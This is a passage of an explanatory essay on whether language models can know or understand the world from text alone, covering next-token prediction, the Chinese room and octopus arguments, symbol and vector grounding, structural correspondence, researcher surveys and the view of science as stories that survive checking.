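# Whether language models can know things from text alone, and the view of understanding as stories that survive scrutiny

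## What a language model is, and what the dispute is about

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. It writes by adding its prediction to the text and then predicting again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on programs of this kind. They produce fluent answers on almost any subject, but people disagree sharply about whether those answers reflect knowledge. Some hold that a program can learn a good deal about the world from text alone. Others hold that it learns only patterns of words, and that readers supply the rest. Philosophers doubted that machines could master language long before computers existed. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) notes that Descartes thought it inconceivable that a machine could give a fitting answer to whatever anyone said to it, though he believed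 the dullest person could.

### Predicting the next token

Researchers call the pieces of text tokens. A token is a word or part of a word: common words usually have a token to themselves, while a rarer one such as "Leiden" may split into "Lei" and "den". Given all the tokens so far, a language model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole text then follows by multiplication. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, gives the rule, known as the chain rule of probability. Written out factor by factor, it runs:

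$$P(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n) = P(t_1) \times P(t_2 \mid t_1) \times P(t_3 \mid t_1, t_2) \times \cdots \times P(t_n \mid t_1, \dots, t_{n-1})$$

The letters t₁ to tₙ stand for the tokens in order, and the upright bar means "given". For the sentence "Polar bears eat seals", a model might give "Polar" a probability of 0.0001 as the first word of a text, "bears" 0.5 after "Polar", "eat" 0.04 after "Polar bears", and "seals" 0.3 after "Polar bears eat". With these invented numbers, the sentence has a probability of 0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.3, or six in ten million. If the model gives "penguins" only 0.01 in the last position, "Polar bears eat penguins" is thirty times less likely. That sentence is also false, since wild penguins and polar bears live at opposite ends of the Earth. The calculation contains no statements about bears or ice, yet the true sentence gets the higher probability. Much of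 the dispute is about how to describe whatever produced that difference.

Training sets the model's weights, the billions or more of stored numbers that determine how input becomes output. The training software runs the model over real text and computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "seals", the penalty is about 1.2 if the model gave it a probability of 0.3, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. The software then adjusts the weights in the direction that would have made the penalty slightly smaller. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the next token. Developers repeat this step over trillions of words.

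Some older language models only counted how often one word followed another, so their guess after "eat" was the same whether the sentence was about polar bears or pandas. A modern model uses all the text before the word it is predicting. To put "seals" after "Polar bears eat" and "bamboo" after "Pandas eat", it has to retain some information about which animal the sentence is about.

The model carries forward its internal activity. Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other tokens, weighted by relevance. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" has to take in information from "class". The activity is different for every input, although the weights stay fixed once training ends. Researchers can record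 this activity, try to extract facts from it with small predictors called probes, and change it to see what happens to the output.

A model that has only been through this training continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow an instruction, so developers train it further. They first show it examples of good conversations, which is still imitation. They then train it on feedback. The model writes answers, people rank them, and a second program learns to predict the rankings. Software adjusts the language model's weights to make answers that the second program scores highly more likely. In mathematics and programming, developers can do without human rankings because software can check whether the answer is right or the code works.

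Training on text rewards a model for matching what somebody wrote, true or false, whereas training on feedback rewards it for giving an answer that passes some test, even if no one has written that answer before. This difference is one reason Millière and Buckner reject what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that a system that learned by predicting tokens can do nothing else. Their other reason, which applies even to a model trained only on text, is that the goal of training shaped the system but does not describe everything the system learned to do.

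The leading models of 2026 have moved further from pure text. They take in images, run code and search the web. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that an agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it gets feedback from the world about the word "delete". They add that this feedback mostly reaches the model as more text, and changes its weights only if developers later train on the record. The "ungrounded" model in the dispute is therefore a limiting case, a model trained only on text. It is useful because it isolates what text can do, but conclusions about it do not automatically apply to the products people now use.

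### Five questions that run together

Suppose a text-only model writes "Polar bears eat seals". We can ask at least five questions about this, and many disputes arise because the two sides are addressing different ones.

There is little dispute that language models can write fluent sentences. A standard test gives a model "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is". Modern models correctly favor "are", and they do well on a wide range of subtler constructions. But a fluent sentence can be false, as "Polar bears eat penguins" is, so fluency doesn't settle whether a model knows or understands anything.

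Part of the dispute is whether a language model represents facts. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses as standing for it. A model's activity might differ reliably between sentences about meat-eaters and sentences about plant-eaters without the difference affecting its choice of the next word. To show that the model uses the information, an experimenter has to alter the activity and see the output change to match. Philosophers usually add that a representation must be able to be wrong. Suppose flies set off a state in a frog's brain, and bees occasionally do too. On a purely causal theory, the state means "fly or bee" and is never mistaken. The usual solution appeals to the state's function, so that it is about flies if evolution or learning selected it for detecting them. Millière and Buckner see a difficulty here for language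 models, because next-token prediction plainly selects for states that track grammar, but less obviously for states whose function is to track things in the world, such as bears.

One question is whether a model's words refer, for example whether "seals" in its output picks out the animals. Grounding is a connection between a word or internal state and the thing it is about that does not run only through other words. A person with nothing but a dictionary in an unknown language could go from entry to entry forever without making such a connection. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on philosophy, psychology and computer science, notes that some writers ground symbols in perceptual experience, that roboticists ground language in action and perception, and that others stretch the term to cover almost any link between symbols or senses. A related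 distinction is between form, the marks of a text, and meaning, what people use those marks to say about something outside the text. The best-known thought experiments in the dispute, the Chinese room and the octopus, both depend on the difference between form and meaning.

Whether a model knows that polar bears eat seals depends partly on what "know" means. Philosophers usually take knowledge to require true belief, and most add a further condition to rule out lucky guesses. People disagree about whether any current AI system has beliefs. A system without beliefs knows nothing in this sense, however reliable its answers. In everyday speech, someone who says a chatbot "knows" the capital of Peru usually means only that its answer can be relied on.

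Does the model understand? Someone can know that bears eat seals from one line in a quiz book, but understanding seems to require more, such as a grasp of why bears eat seals in particular, why sea ice matters to the hunt, and what would happen if the ice disappeared. Philosophers dispute whether understanding also requires consciousness, but the five questions can largely be answered without settling that.

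### What understanding could be

Chen and colleagues start from the commonsense idea that to understand something is to see how it hangs together. Accounts of understanding soon diverge from there, and they sort them into two families. On a model-based account, understanding depends on a system's internal structure, such as a representation of how one thing depends on another. On an ability-based account, it depends on whether the system can predict, solve problems, and answer questions about what would have happened otherwise. Either account can include extra requirements. One is that the internal structure or ability came from direct or indirect contact with the thing understood. The other is that the system has some relevant subjective experience.

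Their main illustration is a pair of imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP is a table of measurements. EQUATION ignores air resistance and computes the distance as ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION gets 76%. Someone who thinks understanding consists of scoring well on tests should say that LOOK-UP understands falling better. Someone who thinks scores are only evidence of what is inside a program may well prefer EQUATION because, unlike the table, it contains the relation between time and distance.

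An ability-based account can also favor EQUATION, because EQUATION can handle a time that is missing from the table and LOOK-UP cannot. So the accounts often agree in practice. They differ on what would count as proof, and both kinds of proof are hard to establish. A system could contain the right structure and never use it, like a student who has memorized Newton's law but misapplies it every time. Good performance can also mislead, particularly when developers have tuned a system to the test meant to measure its ability.

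The history requirement seems the hardest for a text-only model to meet, because the model has never encountered a strawberry, for example, except in text. Many of the people who wrote its training text have encountered one directly, and some philosophers think this indirect link is enough. Their critics say the model would need senses and a body, or an intention to communicate.

Chen and colleagues also ask people to specify which system they mean. It might be a whole class of programs, one trained model, a model with tools, or a model together with the people and programs around it. As a human parallel to the last case, they ask whether the scientific community understands consciousness, which is an ordinary question even though it isn't about any single scientist.

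In *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?* (2020), Summers-Stay discussed an early language model that OpenAI had released the year before. Summers-Stay granted that GPT-2 had no senses or experiences, and distinguished "real" understanding, which comes from direct experience, from "abstract" understanding, which comes only from reading. Someone who was not in the Vietnam War can have an abstract understanding of what it was like to fight there, but not a real one. Abstract understanding lets a person define a thing, summarise it, give details about it, use the word properly and answer questions in their own words.

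GPT-2 could do these things, but not well. Asked what "decapitated" meant in a sentence about Indiana Jones ducking into a cave, it produced a series of answers about cutting off and killing, only one of which mentioned a head. It favoured sentences that put polar bears in the Arctic over sentences that put them in the tropics, but distinguished much less between sentences saying the bears were "found" there and "not found" there. It named Barack Obama as the current president in response to one prompt and treated Donald Trump as president in response to others, because its training text spanned several years and nothing in the model reconciled them. These faults of a small, early system are poor evidence about later ones, but they show why it can be hard to say what a model believes.

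A reader raised a still-good objection in the comments, pointing out to Summers-Stay that the ability to define and summarise goes along with the ability to reason in people, but evidently did not in GPT-2, so passing such tests meant less for GPT-2 than for a person. Summers-Stay and another sceptic ended up agreeing about nearly everything GPT-2 could and could not do. Summers-Stay concluded that they were "just using the word 'understand' differently".

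*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports the point that a model can use the word "tickle" without ever having felt a tickle. That is true, and it counts against the claim that a model has understanding from experience. Because the two kinds of understanding are distinct, it leaves open whether text can give a model the other kind.

### How researchers divided

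Mitchell and Krakauer described two camps. One held that large models truly understand language, even if not yet at a human level, and the other that they cannot, because they have no experience or mental models of the world. To show how even the split was, Mitchell and Krakauer cited a survey from that year, which asked language researchers whether they agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". They reported that 51% of the 480 respondents agreed and 49% disagreed.

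The survey report, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), corrects that last figure. Although 480 people completed the survey, the percentages cover only the 327 who had published at least twice in the field's main venues in the previous three years, and exclude anyone who declined to take a side. Respondents also guessed how their colleagues would answer, and their guesses averaged 49%, so they knew the field was divided.

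Agreement rose to 67% for models that also had images or other sensor data. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding, which suggests that some respondents believed a model could learn to understand from text even though text-only tests could not measure that understanding. In the United States, 61% said yes to the text-only question, compared with 31% in Europe. The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined, and its instructions were to use whatever definition the respondent thought the field should use, so an unknown share of the disagreement must be about what the word means.

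The survey ran in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025 and found that 29% considered the systems of the day intelligent. The two figures do not show that researchers changed their minds, because the later survey was about whether existing systems were intelligent and the earlier one was about whether possible systems could understand. Both surveys predate the models of 2026.

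The "stories that survive scrutiny" view, whose best-known sources are the philosopher Karl Popper and the biologist Peter Medawar, holds that scientific understanding consists of freely invented explanatory stories that have withstood checking. For example, air resistance makes EQUATION strictly false for most falling objects, but physicists keep it because it has stood up to measurement wherever drag is slight. If this view is right, making up sentences doesn't separate a language model from a scientist, because scientists make theirs up too. What matters is who or what tests a sentence, what it is tested against, and whether it is thrown out if it fails. A text-only model's training text contains many stories that people have already checked against the world and many that nobody has, and next-token prediction rewards the model for reproducing either.

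## Philosophical arguments about whether text alone can carry meaning

A model can learn about seals from text only if the word "seals" can refer to seals for a system that has never encountered one. Three thought experiments suggest that it can't: John Searle's Chinese room (1980), Stevan Harnad's puzzle about learning Chinese from a dictionary (1990), and Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's story about an octopus (2020), written specifically as an argument about language models.

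### The Chinese room and the dictionary

Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules for which shapes to write in reply, and passes the result out. The rules are so good that the people outside take the answers for those of a native speaker. The argument runs:

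1. A computer program only manipulates symbols according to their shapes.
2. The person in the room does everything that a program for answering Chinese questions would do, and still understands no Chinese.
3. So a computer does not come to understand Chinese by running such a program.

The best-known reply is that the person is one part of a larger system, as a neuron is one part of a brain, and that the room as a whole might understand. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and leave the room, and would still understand nothing. Critics say this only puts one system inside another. No test will settle the dispute, because both sides agree about everything the room does.

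The intuition behind the argument may also be unreliable. A language model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token, which would take a person doing one per second more than 6,000 years. It is hard to be confident about whether such a long process, taken as a whole, would amount to understanding.

Searle's Chinese room argument is about understanding, a notion that *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) complains it leaves unexplained. Harnad asked a narrower question, known as the symbol grounding problem, about how the symbols inside a machine could mean anything without a person to interpret them. Suppose a system that knows no language has to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Looking up words cannot help, because their definitions consist of other words that mean nothing to the system.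 A machine that has only symbols is in the same position, so its symbols have meaning only for the people who read them.

SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd built at MIT in 1968, is an example of meaning that comes from outside. It could obey "Pick up a big red block" in a simulated world of blocks only because Winograd had written rules tying "red" and "block" to features of the simulated objects. Harnad's remedy was to connect some symbols to the senses through stored traces of how things look and detectors for the features that distinguish one category from another. He thought neural networks might supply both.

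Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models don't escape the problem of symbols defined only by other symbols just because they are neural networks. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, which is an improvement on arbitrary symbols. But a text-only model's vectors still come only from text, so Harnad's question of how symbols get their meaning also applies to the vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem.

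A dictionary is a poor stand-in for a model's training text, though, because it defines words and leaves out most of what people know. A more recent thought experiment uses a detailed encyclopaedia of the world written in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read. The book is almost useless on its own. Then someone finds a short text with the same passages in Linear A and English, and the whole encyclopaedia becomes readable.

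The key can be short because the author and the reader had each already tied their words to the same world. Let *g*ₐ be the author's map from features of the world to words of Linear A, and *g*ᵦ the reader's map from the same features to English words. The key supplies

$$g_b \circ g_a^{-1}$$

which runs from a Linear A word back to the feature it names and on to the English word for that feature. A random text with the same amount of information has no such map behind it. A key that turned it into a description of the world would have to contain practically all the facts itself.

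Even without the key, patterns in the encyclopaedia are evidence of what its words mean. Suppose a reader suspects that "gavagai" means either rabbit or cooked meal, and that "snark" means fur. If the probability of "snark" given "gavagai" is close to 1, rabbit is the better guess, and if it is close to 0, cooked meal is. With enough text, such clues might pin down most of the vocabulary, and there are proofs about how far such inference can go. But the reader in this example starts with ideas of rabbits, meals and fur, while a text-only model starts with no such ideas.

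### The octopus on the telegraph line

In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers, A and B, live on neighbouring desert islands and talk by telegraph over an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it breaks the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Their argument can be set out like this:

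1. The octopus has only the signals and the patterns among them.
2. The meaning of a signal is a relation between the signal and what its sender intends to communicate.
3. Nobody can recover those intentions from patterns of signals alone.
4. So the octopus cannot learn what the signals mean, and neither can a language model that learns only from text.

Bender and Koller also concluded that the octopus would eventually give itself away. If A asked how to build a coconut catapult, an octopus that had never come across a coconut would have no useful answer. Their other test prompts included a bear attack and simple arithmetic.

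The prediction about catapults has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, and they expect a superintelligent octopus to do even better. In their retelling, the castaways may never notice the switch.

That change matters because, in the original story, the octopus's failure on new questions was supposed to show that it had missed the meaning. Without that failure, the argument has to rest on the definition of meaning and on the feeling that the signals mean nothing to the octopus, however well it answers. Someone can still defend that position. But good advice about catapults counts against the claim that patterns reveal nothing of what senders had in mind, because the octopus must have learned something about how people describe rope, wood and coconuts, and about what A wants from a catapult.

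Feelings about fluent machines can also mislead people into seeing a mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind that coherent text gives a reader, much as a cloud can give the impression of a face. A's conviction that B is still replying is poor evidence of understanding, and a philosopher's conviction that no mind is there isn't much better as evidence against it.

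*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* starts from the fact that one expression can pick out different things on different occasions. "The bank is closed" might be about a lender or a riverside path, and the paper holds that only the speaker's intention decides which. It argues that language models lack the attitudes needed for such intentions, so their sentences have no meaning at all. A defender of the models could reply that a model's internal activity for "bank" changes with the surrounding text, and that its next sentences usually stick to one reading. This may or may not amount to an intention.

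Coelho Mollo and Millière ask only whether a model's internal states, and the outputs those states help to produce, are about things in the world. They make no claim that a model performs acts such as asserting or promising. On their view, a model could have a state that represents coconuts even if it never meant anything by a sentence the way a speaker does.

### Meaning from relations among words

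Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill have defended a reply that doesn't require a direct link between words and things. On a conceptual-role theory, a representation's meaning depends on its role among other representations. For example, part of having the concept "bachelor" is being ready to infer that a bachelor is unmarried, and part of having the concept "larger" is seeing that if Russia is larger than Canada, and Canada is larger than Peru, then Russia is larger than Peru. A language model's vectors encode many such relations, including loose and colloquial ones that no dictionary lists.

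For some words, knowing which inferences they allow seems to be enough to know what they mean. Anyone who can go from "it is raining" and "it is cold" to "it is raining and it is cold", and back again, seems to fully understand "and" without linking it to any object in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model could learn such words from text as fully as anyone can.

They don't think the same is true of "coconut". Many webs of belief are consistent, and most of them don't describe our world. The geography of a carefully planned fantasy novel, for example, may contain no contradictions. So consistency can't be what makes one web about actual coconuts. A conceptual-role theorist can answer that the web in the training text is no accident, since people formed it while picking, eating and selling coconuts. That seems right to many philosophers, but it adds to the theory by explaining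 the meaning partly by what happened outside the web.

### Reference through other people

Few people have been near enriched uranium, but people can still talk and think about it, even if they know almost nothing about it. Many philosophers of language explain names in a similar way. A speaker whose beliefs about Aristotle are mostly false can still refer to him, because the name was passed down through a chain of speakers that began with people who knew him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have applied this idea to language models, whose words might refer to things because they come from a community whose words already do.

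Coelho Mollo and Millière make a related argument about a model's internal states. People write about a world they see and handle, so that world shapes their text. Even word order can reflect it, as in "veni, vidi, vici", which lists events in the order they happened. A model that learns from such text joins a chain of testimony, and its states can carry information about uranium by way of the people who wrote about it.

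They think much of the dispute over grounding comes from using one word for five different connections.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | "Dog" and dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A word and traces of perception or movement | "Football" and the feel of kicking |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Dog", "pet" and "furry" |
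| Communicative | Two speakers' uses of a word | Checking that both mean the same dog |
| Epistemic | Words and a store of information | A diagnosis program and its medical rules |

Only referential grounding connects words to the world. Sensorimotor grounding links the word "football" to another internal state, the trace of a kick, which leaves unexplained what makes that state about kicking. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. Experimenters often use "grounding" to mean a different connection. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, for example, reports that a link between a word and evidence from a controlled environment can emerge during training.

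Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant called a sensorigraph to distinguish having sensory data from referring to things. Millions of people wear one from birth, and it records everything they perceive and every movement they make. Engineers then train a network to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. Its word for "apple" would be richly connected to the look, taste and weight of apples. But the network would have had no contact with apples itself. It would have only recordings of other people's contact with them, just as a language model has only people's writing.

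They grant that the recordings contain far more information about the world, but see this as a difference of degree. If secondhand contact rules out reference, it does so for both systems. They conclude that a body and senses are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding.

In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad replied that they had missed the difference between direct and indirect grounding. "Apples" is directly grounded for someone who can recognise apples and do things with them. Most words don't need direct grounding. Harnad and colleagues had studied the structure of dictionaries and found that someone who has grounded about 1,000 words can learn all the rest through definitions. Those first words can't themselves be learned from definitions, because the learner wouldn't yet understand the words in the definitions. Harnad argued that blind people can learn about colour from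 conversation because they understand the conversation through their own direct experience of other things. In his view, a robot might ground its words if it could recognise and handle what they refer to on a human scale, but a program with only words could not.

Harnad had only skimmed the full paper and was replying mainly to its abstract, and the two sides are partly answering different questions. Harnad asks what words mean *to* a model, while Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what its states are about. They also disagree, however. The chain of testimony is not circular, since it ends with people who handle apples, but a text-only model has no stock of directly grounded words of its own. Ordinary talk about uranium shows that a particular word can do without direct contact with the thing it names. Every human who talks about uranium has a stock of directly grounded words, though, so the example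 does not show that all of a system's words can do without direct contact at once, which Harnad denies. In a later blog post with the same title as their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that complete dependence on other people is a substantial difference from the biological case.

### Being able to get it wrong

For Coelho Mollo and Millière, a representation must be linked to the world and must also be able to be wrong. They explain error in terms of function, as in the case of the frog and the flies. The obvious function of a model that has only learned to predict text is to predict text, and it performs that function well even when it repeats a common falsehood.

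When a model is trained on human feedback, raters compare its answers partly for truthfulness, and the training favours internal states that helped to produce true answers. A false answer then counts as a failure, and the states behind it count as misrepresenting. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a prompt can temporarily have a similar effect. If someone gives a model a few colour names with their numerical codes and then asks for the code for "cyan", the right answer depends on the colour.

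The weak point is that raters can reward only what they believe. If they share a misconception, training will favour it, so perhaps the function of the model's states is to track what raters will accept rather than the facts. A defender can reply that a state can have the function of representing something even if it is often wrong. Prey animals often take fright when no predator is there, because a false alarm is less harmful than a missed predator, yet their alarm states still represent predators. Raters' approval also depends partly on facts they have looked up. The worry has less force in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

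In the later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that predicting text might sometimes be enough by itself. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the positions of the pieces because this helps with prediction. They also raise the possibility that a model's states have contents that match no human concept, such as a feature of the world that is useful for prediction but that people have never had a reason to name.

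Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the post, objected that engineers also tune simple controllers, such as those that hold a machine at a steady setting, until their internal states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that such a controller does represent something, in a very modest way, since they claim so little for representation. But this makes their result seem minor, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. The best answer is probably that it removes an obstacle, because there would be no point in asking whether a model knew or understood anything about seals if its states could not be about anything. Showing that they can be about things leaves that question open, and Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves think grounded states are unlikely to be enough for knowledge.

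### Shared structure and Newman's objection

People talk about absent, imaginary and future coconuts as readily as about the one on the table, so words are an unreliable sign of what is present. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) sees this as a hurdle for accounts of meaning that rely on chains of information, and looks at structure instead. A map of Paris represents the city partly because its distances match those on the ground. Perhaps a model's internal states can represent things in the same way.

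There are many such matches. In one study that Williams discusses, Abdou and colleagues took colour words that three language models had learned from text and compared the models' activity for those words with a standard map of how people perceive colour. Words for similar colours produced similar activity, and the two arrangements matched modestly, but more closely than chance would explain.

An objection that the mathematician Max Newman published in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell, shows why a match proves so little. Let *A* be a set of internal states and *R* a relation among them, such as "lies further along this direction than". Let *B* be a set of things in the world and *S* a relation among those. The two have the same structure if there is a one-to-one pairing *f* between *A* and *B* such that, for all *x* and *y* in *A*,

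$$R(x, y) \iff S(f(x), f(y))$$

The members of a set *A*, related by *R*, can be paired one to one, in any way, with the members of any set *B* of the same size. We can then define *S* as the relation that holds between two members of *B* exactly when *R* holds between their partners in *A*. By definition, *B* under *S* has the same structure as *A* under *R*. So someone who claims only that a model shares *some* structure with the world, without saying which relations count, is claiming little more than that the world contains enough things.

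Suppose four states in a model lie in an order that matches Lisbon, Madrid, Rome and Athens from west to east. The same order also matches four coins arranged by weight and four queens arranged by date of burial. Allowing only natural relations, such as weight, distance and date, excludes relations invented to produce a match, but the coins and queens still match.

Like most current defenders of structural accounts, Williams answers that a correspondence must pass two tests. First, processing inside the system must respond to the internal structure. The neurons in someone's brain might differ slightly in colour, and the shades might happen to line up with something outside, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades. Second, the system must succeed *because* of the match. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance mirror distances between asteroids in another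 galaxy. Even if the frog's brain uses those distances, their match with the asteroids doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

Place cells in a rat's brain are the standard example of a structure that seems to pass. Each cell is most active in one familiar location, and cells for neighbouring locations strongly excite each other. In several models of route planning, the rat uses these connections to find a short route to a goal. If the connections matched the maze badly, the rat would choose bad routes.

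There is some evidence on whether a language model's processing responds to its internal structure. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick gave models the capital of France and asked for the capital of Poland. They found that certain layers added a vector that turned a state that would have produced "Poland" into one that produced "Warsaw". When they added the same vector in other contexts, "China" tended to become "Beijing" and "Somalia" to become "Mogadishu". Often the vector only moved the right city up the list of candidates, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. Still, the results suggest that relations between states can affect what the model writes.

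The test of success rules out the coins, because swapping two of them breaks the match between their order and the model's states but leaves the model's answers as good as before. Whether a change in the world affects the model's success depends on its task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news has hardly spread, so most people still write "Warsaw", and so does the model, which nobody has retrained. The model now fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds as well as before if its task is to predict what people write.

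Williams chooses between these descriptions by looking at how the model was trained. A model that has only learned to predict text has prediction as its task, while one trained further on human feedback can have the task of answering truthfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree. Other philosophers would look at what people now use the model for, whatever its training rewarded, because researchers who study a model's parts usually want to explain how those parts contribute to what the model does now. On that view, even a pure predictor gets the question about Poland wrong if someone is using it to look up capitals. The choice of description depends on what one wants to explain, and no experiment on the model will settle it.

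Whichever description one chooses, the model may still correspond to word statistics rather than to colours. The statistics of colour words resemble the arrangement of colours, so a model that used only those statistics would match the colours as a side effect. This is a much more serious alternative than asteroids or coins, because word statistics plainly could explain the model's success.

Williams proposes an experiment that could help here. The city people most often mention alongside a country is not always its capital. For Australia it is Sydney, and for Nigeria it is Lagos. The experiment would alter a model's activity to fit the real relation between countries and capitals more closely, then alter it to fit the word associations more closely, and compare the effects on performance. For a pure predictor, better performance would mean giving more probability to what people actually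 write. Even by that measure, fitting the word associations might not improve performance more, because a model continuing a text by someone who is bad at geography might start from the real capital and work away from it.

Chen, Gan and colleagues ran an experiment close to this one in 2023. They used a probe to find the directions in two models' activity that corresponded to latitude and longitude, then pushed the activity for a named city along them. Pushing it away from the city's true position made the models much worse at naming the country, while pushing it toward the true position helped only slightly. Williams has reservations because the experimenters scored the answers by whether they were true, although both models had learned only to predict text, and because they did not compare the effect with that of altering word associations.

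Requiring that the model actually use a structure answers Newman's objection in principle, because only a few of the endlessly many matching structures could explain what the model gets right. Researchers still have to check case by case whether the model is using real geography or word association, and the answer for capitals may not hold for colours.

### What it would take to know

A map of Poland represents Warsaw but doesn't know where Warsaw is. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) examine how much more than this a language model can do. They grant it "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities, as opposed to the "worldly" knowledge that people ordinarily have. A model that reliably answers questions about Polish cities has instrumental knowledge, regardless of how it produces the answers. It comes closer to worldly knowledge if it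 answers by using a world model, an internal structure that mirrors how the cities are arranged and helps it plan and act successfully.

In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson rejected Yildirim and Paul's proposal. They find language models impressive and think they may be useful to cognitive science, but they argue that Yildirim and Paul mistake a model for an agent. They also object to what the proposal implies about causal understanding. A weather model shows why the distinction between agents and models matters. When it computes that rain is likely tomorrow, most people would say that the forecaster who reads the output knows this and that the program does not.

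The comparison isn't exact, because scientists build a weather model to represent the weather, while language models, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note, are mostly engineered products with practical uses. They add that the word "model" can mislead. Calling something a model doesn't prove that it is *only* a model, particularly once developers have connected it to tools and given it tasks. To show that such a system still isn't an agent, Goddu and colleagues would have to appeal to what it can and can't do, or to an account of agency that requires more, such as a living body.

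Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald ask whether language models are more like libraries or like librarians. A library contains the date of the Battle of Hastings but doesn't know it, whereas a librarian who has read the books does. Models resemble libraries in that their information came from human authors, but they also write sentences that no author wrote, presumably including instructions for a coconut catapult. Producing something new isn't enough to make a model like a librarian, because a pocket calculator also gives answers to sums that nobody has written down. The librarian has beliefs and some purpose in answering, which the library and the calculator lack.

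Suppose a model names every country's capital correctly, however people phrase the question. Two researchers might agree on this, on which internal structures produced the answers, and on everything the model would write in other circumstances. One says that the model knows the capitals. The other disagrees, on the view that knowledge requires belief and belief requires a conscious subject. Learning more about capitals, or about how the model handles them, wouldn't settle the disagreement, because they disagree about what "know" and "belief" mean, and perhaps about consciousness.

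People use "know" in more than one way. Speakers follow rules of grammar that they could not state, and linguists and philosophers often call this tacit knowledge. Some philosophers apply this notion to language models, since it requires internal structure that systematically produces the right behaviour but not conscious belief. Someone who says a model has tacit knowledge of geography and someone who says it knows no geography may not disagree about any facts.

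Other disagreements are about facts. Does the model still answer correctly when a question contains a false assumption? After reading a reliable report that Poland has moved its capital, does it use the new capital in later answers, including about where foreign embassies are likely to be? Can it work out what would happen if someone intervened in a situation that no text describes? The answers can differ between systems, so it may be a mistake to argue about language models as a class. Freire and colleagues recommend separating what a system observably does from claims about the capacities behind it, and judging each capacity separately. They also warn that the grammar of a sentence can assume a conclusion. For example, "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" treats the program as a speaker without any argument that it is one.

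Whether a language model has justification for what it says depends partly on facts about the model and partly on what counts as justification. Many philosophers hold that knowledge differs from a lucky guess because it rests on good grounds, and a sceptic may say that a model has only text and therefore no grounds. A defender can reply that text is testimony, and that most people also learned from testimony that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. People, however, can give more weight to an atlas than to a joke. Researchers can test whether a model does too by training it on conflicting sources and seeing which ones its answers follow. If it reliably follows the better sources, the sceptic will have to explain what else having grounds requires.

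## The argument that science consists of stories that survive checking

One thing that having grounds might require is that somebody has checked. The "stories that survive scrutiny" view makes checking central to science, and its defenders use it to answer the complaint that a language model only makes things up. Their argument runs like this:

1. Scientists invent explanations before they have evidence that those explanations are true.
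2. Neither the way someone arrived at an explanation nor how convincing it sounds shows whether it is true.
3. Some of these explanations become scientific knowledge because people repeatedly criticise and test them, and drop or repair the ones that fail.
4. So "it only makes up stories" describes half of what scientists do.
5. So the fact that a language model makes up stories does not, by itself, show that it can't understand anything.

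Medawar (1964) argued in *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* that researchers need some expectation before they can choose an experiment or decide which observations matter. Many people instead picture researchers gathering facts until a theory emerges, which Medawar blamed partly on journal articles that present results before discussing their meaning, as if the researcher had started with an empty mind. In his view, hypotheses "arise by guesswork", and no logical method produces them. The chemist August Kekulé thought of the benzene molecule as a ring after dreaming of a snake that tried to swallow its own tail, but the dream isn't evidence for or against the ring.

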